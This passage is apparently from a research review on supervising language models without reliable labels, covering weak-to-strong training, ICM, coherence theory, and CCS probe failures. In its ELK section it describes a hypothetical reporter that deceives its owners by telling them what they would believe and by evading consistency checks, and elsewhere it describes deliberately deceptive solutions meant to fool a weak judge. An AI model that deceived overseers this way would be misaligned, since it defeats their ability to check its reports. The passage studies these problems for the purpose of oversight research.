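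Lang and colleagues base the choice on what the student knows. They train it to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The training questions need correct answers but can come from a different dataset. The student answers each one, and the researchers mark the question "know" or "don't know" according to whether the answer was right. On the target task, where they don't have correct answers, they use the student's own answer as the label when P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise they use the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

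The table shows the PGR of this method with GPT-2 as the supervisor.

| Method | Science questions (SciQ) | Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | Commonsense questions about a text (CosmosQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training on weak labels | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective use of weak labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

Selection did best on all three datasets and, unlike the confidence loss, did not fail on BoolQ. But it closed less than half of the gap on two of the datasets.

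It also depends on whether the student can recognize what it knows on unfamiliar tasks. Lang and colleagues trained the P(IK) estimate on grade-school science questions and tested how often it ranked a question the student could answer above one it couldn't. They describe the transfer as decent overall. The estimate scored 89% on other science questions, but only 48% on grade-school mathematics, which is no better than the 50% expected by chance.

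Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look at the supervisor instead. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer is correct, again using a different dataset for which they have correct answers. They then apply this "trust function" to the weak labels and train the student on the most trusted ones.

On general-knowledge and science questions, students trained this way nearly matched students trained on correct answers. In five of eight pairings of supervisor and student, there was no statistically significant difference, and in one the filtered weak labels were better. The gain was largest for a 13-billion-parameter student from the OLMo family. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, as Hase and colleagues do:

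| How the researchers chose the weak labels | Student's accuracy | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 73.8% | 0% |
| At random | 74.7% | 12% |
| Supervisor's confidence | 75.1% | 18% |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 76.7% | 39% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 96% |
| Correct answers instead of weak labels | 81.2% | 100% |

Confidence and agreement, both unlabeled signals, were much less useful here than a filter trained on correct answers to other questions. The difference was smaller with models from the Qwen family, where even randomly chosen weak labels recovered 71% to 87%.

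The mathematics results need more caution. The supervisor scored only 4.3% on the test, yet a student trained on a filtered selection of its answers recovered 92% of the gain from training on correct labels. Training on a random selection of its answers recovered 72%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the filter. Trust functions also became less accurate when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so an overseer would need correct answers to tasks that resemble the hard one fairly closely.

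### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Overseers can often improve a label by spending more on it, for example by giving an expert a week instead of an hour. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a fixed budget between good labels, which they priced at $1 each, and weak ones at 10 cents. (The prices are only relative, as a good label on a really hard task would cost far more.) They trained Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the good ones. Averaged over five sets of yes-no questions, the best way to spend the money depended on how much there was:

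- **Up to $64:** buy only weak labels. The budget is too small for the model to learn the task from good ones.
- **From $256 to just under $1,024:** buy both. The model soon learns most of what the weak labels can teach it, and good labels then improve it further.
- **$1,024 or more:** buy only good labels.

In a related comparison on three datasets, the best mixture for a budget of $257 had about nine weak labels for every good one, with roughly half the money spent on each type. Using the good labels on the questions where the model was least confident after training on the weak labels raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Adding two worked examples to each question raised accuracy by up to 5 points at some budgets, even though the examples had weak labels. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient to the model.

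An OpenAI experiment suggests that starting with weak labels can help because it makes the right concept easier to find in the model, even though training on weak labels alone gave worse answers. A linear probe fitted to a model's activations with correct labels was right 72% of the time on average. Training the model on weak labels first raised the accuracy of a probe fitted the same way to 78%. A model trained entirely on correct labels reached 82%.

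Label quality becomes more important relative to quantity as models improve. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, Mallen and Belrose found that 1,024 good labels were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B, but not reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten labels, although OpenAI's later training of that model may have made the exam unusually easy for it. If the trend continues, overseers of very capable models may gain more from a few dozen labels that experts spend weeks checking than from thousands of quick ones, as long as the experts can get them right.

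## Whether label-free training brings out abilities beyond human judgment

The strongest evidence that developers can train a model well without human labels comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' method for training a base model on labels it generates itself. On one task, the trained model was much more accurate than people. Judging whether ICM can bring out superhuman abilities more generally requires knowing what the model could already do and how much of the improvement came from simply showing it what the task was.

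### How ICM chooses labels

ICM turns a task into claims, such as "this solution to the problem is correct", for the model to label "True" or "False". It then searches for a set of labels that fit together.

The main measure of fit is mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The algorithm hides one label, puts the other examples and their labels into the prompt, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

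P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

Here D is the labeled set, and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow one pattern that the model recognizes.

Unfortunately, "everything is true" is also a pattern, and a very predictable one. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty, I(D), that counts contradictions between labels. The rules are simple. For example, two solutions with different final answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. The full score is

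U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

A small example shows how the parts of the score work together. Suppose the model has to label four claims about harmlessness:

1. "Stop eating for two weeks" is more harmless diet advice than "eat smaller portions".
2. "Eat smaller portions" is more harmless diet advice than "stop eating for two weeks".
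3. "Mix bleach and ammonia" is more harmless advice for a blocked drain than "use a plunger".
4. "Use a plunger" is more harmless advice for a blocked drain than "mix bleach and ammonia".

The table compares four of the sixteen possible labelings, using made-up probabilities and an α of 1. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Pattern | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
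| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, true, true, true | Everything is true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| False, true, false, true | Safer advice is more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | Riskier advice is more harmless | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, true, true, false | None | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |

Labeling every statement "true" would score best if only predictability counted. The penalty rules that out, which leaves the correct labeling with the best score. Reversing every correct label would be just as consistent, but the result is less predictable to the model because it has learned what "harmless" means. CCS can't tell "true" from "false" this way because it never uses the meaning of the words.

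Trying every labeling is impossible for real datasets, because even 100 claims have more than 10³⁰ of them. ICM searches step by step instead:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds likeliest in light of the current set.
3. It repairs any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the one with the best score.
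4. If the score has gone up, it keeps the change. If the score has gone down, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the bigger the drop and the longer the search has run.

With the study's settings, the algorithm would accept a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps it avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set. It can also return to an example and change its label. When Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels on one dataset, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

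The repair step matters more than one would expect from the formula. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30, so a contradiction lowers the score only a little compared with how much a gain in predictability raises it. They found that maximizing the score without repairs left many contradictions.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for the math task and the 70-billion-parameter version for the others.

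| Task | Accuracy of the untrained model | ICM accuracy | Comparison with training on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K verification: is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 48% | 77.0% | Matches correct labels |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question about a common misconception correct? | 60% | 90.9% | Matches correct labels |
| Alpaca: which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 68.0% | Beats labels from human annotators |

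The Alpaca result doesn't require any superhuman ability. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. Individual annotators' labels are a noisy measure of what the majority prefers, and the model's own labels were more accurate.

Wen and colleagues tested whether these tasks are so easy that any roughly correct labels would do. They made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these always worked less well. They suspect that ICM's labels do better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors are probably the model's own misconceptions, which training on them would reinforce.

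The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. These checks would not have caught a leak that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). The consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct answers to decide which candidate answers to a question had to share a label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The candidates include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the rule required the same label for all four. A model that knows London is a capital could therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. The 90.9% is probably too high as a result, though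 nobody has measured by how much.

### A task that people do badly

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task that models do much better than people, picking which of two blog posts was written by a man. The bloggers had reported their gender, so the correct answers were known. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, were right about 60% of the time on 100 test examples. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse.

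This shows that a label-free method can produce a model more accurate than the people who would otherwise have labeled its training data. It also meets one requirement of a realistic test, because the annotators couldn't have reliably identified ICM's mistakes.

In other ways the task is a poor stand-in for superhuman judgment. Guessing a blogger's gender relies on many weak statistical clues in word choice and subject matter, and training to predict huge amounts of text prepares a model well to notice them. Judging a research plan or a long proof requires reasoning about whether each part works. A model may be far better than people at the first kind of task but only slightly better, or worse, at the second.

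The model also had few human errors to imitate, because the internet contains very few examples of people guessing bloggers' genders wrongly. There was therefore no popular wrong answer for ICM to find. The gender task doesn't test how well ICM works when a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else. Fabien Roger, who later supervised the January 2026 study, said in a forum discussion that his excitement about the method would depend on how well it works in that case.

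There may have been little hidden ability to bring out. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment, the untrained model was already right about 75% of the time, against roughly 65% in the original study. Prompting with many correct labels raised this to only 78%. They weren't sure why their starting point was higher, but thought the wording of the prompt might be part of the reason. By their figures, the model was well ahead of the annotators before any label-free method was applied, and ICM could have added only a few percentage points.

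### Training an assistant without preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM in place of the human ratings in RLHF. In the first version of the study, they did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. They took nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data Anthropic had used for the public version of the model and ignored the human labels. ICM labeled 6,000 of the examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. This final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

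They then trained two assistants, one against each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one. The judge was the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this result depends on how good that reward model's preferences were. Both assistants were far behind the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

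In the revised version (January 2026), the researchers moved to a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the results were more mixed. The new assistant did better than its human-supervised counterpart on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Tests of the reward models suggest why. Wen and colleagues trained them on either 512 or about 5,000 pairs of replies:

| Model | RewardBench score with ICM, 512 pairs | RewardBench score with ICM, 5,000 pairs | ICM compared with human labels for the same 5,000 pairs |
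| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | Slightly better |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | Worse on average |

When people labeled only 512 pairs and ICM labeled 5,000, ICM's labels produced better reward models, by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. When expert labels are scarce, this is the most important comparison. But when people labeled all 5,000 pairs, Sonnet learned more from their labels than from its own. The difference was clearest on a set of hard chat comparisons and a set of math problems, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

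Wen and colleagues point out that a model's existing abilities limit any unsupervised method, so good outside labels should sometimes work better, especially in subjects such as mathematics. They still expect label-free methods to beat human supervision once models are superhuman at the tasks. That prediction is reasonable, but the change from Haiku to Sonnet doesn't support it, because Sonnet, the stronger model, made better labels and also made better use of human ones.

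ICM originally put all the labeled examples into one prompt, which is impossible when each is thousands of words long, so the revised study had to change the algorithm. The newer version divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and has it relabel the group left out. Labels that survive several rounds are ones the model can predict from the rest of the data.

### A taste for poems about the sun

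ICM also failed a test that Wen and colleagues designed for it to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice, but the instructions were only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The model already had a standard for good poems, and nothing it was given showed that this person's was different.

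Developers often want behavior that differs from a model's default reading of its instructions. For example, a company may have its own view of when an assistant should refuse a request or how blunt it should be with a customer. Label-free training can't discover these preferences because it can only apply the meaning the model already gives to a word such as "helpful" or "harmless".

In a blog post about the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that ICM does not remove the need for human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles for an assistant), because it gives developers limited control over the resulting model. The paper adds that people still have to check whether the model interprets those principles as intended, and suggests using scalable oversight to do so. So people who can't label the hard examples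 would still have to judge how the model labeled them, although checking its understanding of a principle may be easier than checking every answer.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

To find out which parts of ICM were responsible for its results, Shrivastava and colleagues built several less compute-intensive methods from its components and ran them on the same datasets.

One simple baseline was a prompt containing a few examples with random labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. The example showed the model what sort of question to expect and what form the answer should take, even though the label was useless. The original prompts may also have made the untrained models look worse than they were. Those prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to produce a number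 instead of a word. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama "The capital of France is " with such a space, it continued with a distance from Spain.

Their best method adds two steps. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompt when it labels the next batch. Between rounds, a program makes the labels consistent. For each math problem, it finds the solution that the model is most confident is correct, marks every solution with the same final answer as true, and marks the others as false. The table shows what share of the gap between the untrained model and one given correct labels each method closed across the datasets.

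| Method | Labels used as examples in a prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The random labels were only a starting point for fine-tuning, because the model used the examples to produce new labels and then trained on those.

Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the main reason for ICM's success, because removing the consistency rules often left its best results intact. Shrivastava and colleagues found bootstrapping and consistency most useful. These conclusions are closer than they sound, because a model that sees the previous batch while labeling the next will tend to produce labels that predict one another, even though the algorithm never calculates how well they do. But the elaborate search seems unnecessary on these datasets.

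The method is also slow because each step recalculates the probability of every label in the set. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly quadruples the work. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished the batch of 256. On the gender task, they peaked at about 65% and dropped to 60%. Wen's team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems. A method that is accurate only briefly is not much use to an overseer without correct answers, who wouldn't know when to stop the search.

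In the most informative experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues used more training data. The original study had trained on about 2,000 examples per task, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. Increasing the training set to about 30,000 examples raised the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels by roughly 10 percentage points. Most of the label-free methods didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy, close to guessing. Generating the labels once, instead of updating them during training, prevented the drop, but the extra data still didn't help. Nobody tried ICM itself at this size, so it could conceivably do better.

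### Eliciting old skills and teaching new ones

Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs gave the models new abilities, whereas the smaller ones mostly brought out abilities they already had. Test scores alone don't distinguish teaching from eliciting, because in both cases a model does badly before training and well afterward.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring it in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, and after each answer both of them train their copies on it in the same way. Answers that the model already expects take few bits to send, while surprising ones take more. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost minus what the same number of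 new answers would cost with the finished model:

EDL = (bits to send the n training labels during learning) − n × (average bits per new label afterward)

It measures how much information the model has absorbed from the labels that also helps with new questions. Suppose Alice sends 100 yes-or-no answers, and the untrained model gives each a probability of one half:

| What happens during training | Bits for the 100 training labels | Bits for 100 new labels afterward | EDL |
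| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting: the first two labels cost 1 bit each, and the rest cost 0.1 | 11.8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Teaching: the cost falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| The labels are random, so there is nothing to learn | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first two models end up equally good, but one needed about 25 times as much information to get there.

A single example can be enough to elicit an ability because it may show the model which of several known tasks to do. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows the model which kind of answer the user wants but doesn't teach it to add.

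Teaching a model usually requires examples of everything it has to learn. If a skill has 100 separate parts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover every part. The model would need more if one example of each part weren't enough. Donoway and colleagues describe such cases as toy models and don't expect real training to follow them exactly.

Experiments support the general idea. *Bits That Count* (2026) used the same measure and found that a few bits, often from a single example, could bring out a large share of a model's best performance when the model already had the capability. Ten to 100 parameters can't hold much new knowledge, yet *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training that many, chosen at random, can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

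If training on 2,000 correct labels mostly elicits what the model has already learned, matching that training shows that ICM can elicit it too, but correct labels may still have more to offer. Shrivastava and colleagues write that closing most of this gap is "not a very high bar". Their 30,000-example result and the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant's losses on mathematics and code both fit the view that a model can learn things from outside labels that it can't learn from its own.

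The larger gap has other possible explanations. The Alpaca labels record people's preferences, so a model trained on 30,000 of them might learn the annotators' tastes rather than a better understanding of helpfulness. The label-free methods might also have failed because the training was unstable. Measuring EDL in these experiments could help settle the question, but nobody has done so.

For overseers, distinguishing the abilities a model already has from those it lacks is more useful than a general verdict on whether label-free training works. If a model learned in pretraining to recognize flawed experiments but doesn't normally point them out, the right label-free method might get it to do so, even if no person could have provided the labels. If it never learned to recognize them, training it to make its guesses agree with one another won't teach it how. It would need other feedback, such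 as the results of real experiments.

### A theory of why coherence helps

None of this explains why labels that fit together should be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain it with an idea from data compression. Their theory covers a family of methods. Debate between two copies of a model is an exact instance, and bootstrapping and ICM are closely related.

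Take a list of questions and one answer to each. A computer could store the answers compactly by using a pretrained model's predictions as a code, with short codes for answers that the model expects. Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as minus the number of bits this takes:

χ = Σ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The most coherent set of answers is the one the model can compress most. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, except that the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. This takes more computation, which Qiu and colleagues say is why ICM works only for tasks with a few possible answers, such as true or false.

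In a simplified version of their example of coherence, a model gives a 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each other likely combination, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Storing the mayonnaise answers takes 1.74 bits and storing the mustard and ketchup answers takes 2.51, so the mayonnaise pair is more coherent, even though mustard is the likelier answer for burgers alone (35% against 30%) and ketchup is likelier for fries alone.

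The example also shows that the most coherent set of answers, though the most likely to be entirely correct, may not get the most questions right on average. If the model's probabilities are right, answering "mustard" and "ketchup" will get 35% of the questions right on average, while answering "mayonnaise" twice will get only 30%.

The theory's guarantees apply when developers have correct answers to some of the questions. Many different sets of answers will agree with those labels, and most will be wrong elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues choose the set with the highest accuracy on the labeled questions after subtracting a penalty for the number of bits it takes to store. With N labels and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of this set on all the questions is at least

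1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2B + log₂ e

B is the number of bits that the pretrained model needs to store all the correct answers. Suppose there are 10,000 labels and δ is 1%. If the correct answers take 50 bits, accuracy will be at least 85%. If they take 500, the guarantee falls to 55%. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when the pretrained model assigns low probability to the correct answers.

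The main theorem gives a minimum accuracy for the worst cases (those with a very small δ). This minimum is highest when the predictions of the model used for compression are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. They add that the method with the best worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily the best in practice, and they haven't compared theirs with other ways of penalizing complicated answers.

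The theorem gives limited support to purely label-free training because it assumes N correct labels, whereas ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pretraining data can substitute for those labels, so that maximizing coherence alone has much the same effect. The condition on the pretrained model is also hard to meet for superhuman tasks. Pretraining brings a model close to the process that generates human text, which includes people's mistakes and contains few correct answers to questions that people can't answer. Even the best available model may therefore need many bits to encode the correct answers.

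The experiments are small but encouraging. A 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school math problems, using its other answers as examples. After 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. Accuracy on new problems also rose, from roughly 30% to 40%.

Another experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to judge GPT-5's solutions to advanced math problems. Some solutions were honest, and others were deliberately wrong but convincing. When the small model judged the solutions by how probable it found each one, it favored the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues also measured how much more predictable the solutions to related problems became when the model saw them together, and on this measure the honest ones scored higher. This experiment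 is closer to overseeing a superhuman model than the gender task is, because the judge was far too weak to do the math. But GPT-5 wrote the wrong solutions because it was told to, and a model trained to deceive might write them differently.

Qiu and colleagues also consider the objection that maximizing coherence might lead to a conspiracy theory, which can be very coherent. They reply that a pretrained model has been trained on much text that contradicts most conspiracy theories, so these will be hard for it to compress. This reply works well for fringe beliefs, but less well for mistakes that most of the training text shares. They leave open whether the knowledge in a pretrained model is enough to single out one best set of answers. ICM's good benchmark results don't settle this because, as Canavan and colleagues point out, the datasets used to test such methods often contain no pattern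 more salient than truth.

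## Whether label-free methods find the truth or another consistent concept

True answers are consistent with one another, but so are the answers most people would give, and often those of a political party or a fictional character. When several concepts pass the same consistency test, something other than the test determines which one a method finds.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would think

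Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an AI system that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. The system controls a vault full of machinery, and its plans are often too complicated for its owners to follow. One component, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted footage the owners will like. One such plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

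The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if its internal calculations reflect that the camera will be filming a picture. The owners want this information, so they train another component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train the reporter only on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and gives that answer.

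| Case | Can people tell what happened? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | No | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, nothing in training favors the direct translator. If the owners mislabel even a few examples, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. Checking a claim against its negation doesn't help either. In the last case, the human simulator's answers are that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has taken it and that the camera is working. These answers agree with one another because they describe a coherent but false situation.

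Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing answers across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but in one the picture slips and the tampering becomes visible. A human simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the owners might notice the odd pattern. But a reporter could learn to anticipate such comparisons, or play what the researchers call the "look consistent game".

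Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always find some way to pass consistency checks. Otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually need further principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. Cheating might still be harder than honesty, because if the owners can compare any case with any other, a dishonest reporter may have to think through so many cases that honest translation takes less computation. For this reason, they call their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

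They were looking for a training method that works however a model reasons internally, so a counterexample only has to show that a method could fail. It doesn't show how often the method would fail.

### Why any concept can satisfy the CCS loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) first proves that nothing in the CCS loss is specific to truth, then examines how CCS fails in practice.

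CCS trains a probe to give a "Yes" statement and its "No" counterpart probabilities that add up to 1 and are close to 0 or 1. Now take any way of sorting questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Build a probe that gives the "Yes" statement the probability h and the "No" statement 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

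So the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, whatever h stands for. For example, the probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions an animal:

| Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22+59=81? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

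This probe is right half the time, which is what guessing would achieve, and its loss is perfect.

A second theorem covers probes whose probabilities aren't exactly 0 or 1. It uses the version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, so reversing a probe's answers to any subset of the questions leaves the loss unchanged. With 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers have the same loss.

The theorems are less damaging to CCS than they may sound, because they allow the probe to be any function. CCS uses a linear probe, which can sort questions only along a direction in the model's activations, and most of those 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers don't correspond to such a direction. Supervised training also doesn't determine how a model answers unlabeled questions, although the labels do fix the answers to the others. The theorems do show that if CCS finds truth, it does so because of the model's activations, the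 prompt and the training procedure, not the logic of the loss.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds when the text contains a distraction. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. For each test, they trained 50 probes from different random starting weights. They also tried two simpler methods. PCA finds the direction in which the contrast pairs differ most, and k-means divides the pairs into two clusters.

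In the first experiment, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

It's surprising that CCS can find the word, since both statements in a contrast pair end with it. One explanation, from an online discussion of the results, is that the model represents a combination of the word and the label. This combination has one value for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and another for the opposite pairings. Normalization removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves this combination intact. Removing all such combinations would also remove truth, which depends on whether the label matches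 the review. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that models generally represent combinations like this.

Real datasets rarely contain anything as crude as "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next added a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, and nothing about Alice's beliefs.

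In the last of these experiments, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and worked examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong topic for a text about a company. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, although those same probes did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers.

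A model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract. The researchers had to repeat Alice's explicit opinion several times to get a clear effect, and the unstated opinion didn't mislead the probes at all. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, which suggests that the distractions hadn't erased the answers from the activations.

Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the researchers told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. A method that detects a model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. An overseer without the answers also can't tell which prompt works best, so the effect is hard to exploit.

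### Whether the right concept can still be identified

Burns had already suggested a way around this problem, but it depends on a model having only a few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and networks can store a very large number of features.

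Nobody has counted the features, and the evidence on whether CCS finds characters' beliefs is mixed. The Google DeepMind researchers also built a dataset of claims that people with a certain political stance tend to get wrong, hoping to show that CCS can find those people's beliefs, but the resulting probes were inaccurate and disagreed with one another. Most of the researchers remained at least 90% confident that CCS can find such beliefs, but they have shown it clearly only for opinions that they wrote into the prompt.

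Even a short list of candidates could be hard to narrow down. Burns's test for separating a model's belief from human opinion uses questions that people can't answer, so it wouldn't rule out the beliefs of a simulated character who knows more than people do. Simulating such characters might be useful to a superhuman model. For example, it might simulate an agent just like itself, except wrong about the question under discussion, to work out what would follow.

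One commenter questioned whether a base model has any beliefs of its own. It is trained only to predict what people write, so on this view it contains only simulations of people, and the closest thing it has to an opinion is an average of theirs. Further training as an assistant might give it an opinion of its own.

Another reply to the identification problem is to add constraints until only truth satisfies them. Further rules of logic and probability would probably eliminate "Banana", but they would be less effective against Alice, because a sensible character's beliefs also follow those rules. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the same research, suggests using interpretability to look for differences in how models represent truth and other concepts. If such differences exist, this is a more promising way to separate truth from those concepts.

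ICM, the method from Wen and colleagues, adds mutual predictability. This rules out labels that follow no pattern, but Alice's opinions follow one, so it does not rule them out. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* also reports that a probe based on mutual predictability performed about as well as CCS. The researchers found this unsurprising because both methods favor a wide separation between the two groups of examples.

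Another advantage of ICM over CCS is that its prompts name the concept, such as "helpful". A researcher replicating the work of Wen and colleagues thought that these names and the consistency rules contributed much more than mutual predictability did. If so, ICM's success in finding the intended concept depends largely on whether naming it in the prompt is enough to steer the method away from a more prominent one.

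### Testing the methods on less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues tested this in early 2026, along with two other difficulties that standard benchmarks leave out. They used Llama 3.1, mostly in its 8-billion-parameter version, and had the model judge each claim immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Their methods used either no labels or labels for a much easier task:

| Method | How it judges a claim | Labels used |
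| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | Does the same after showing examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Does the same after showing examples that the model labeled in earlier rounds | None |
| CCS and PCA | Use a direction found in unlabeled contrast pairs | None |
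| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from simple statements about which number is larger | Easy |
| Mixed loss | Uses a direction that suits both the unlabeled hard examples and the labeled easy ones | Easy |
| Ensembles | Combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions | None or easy |

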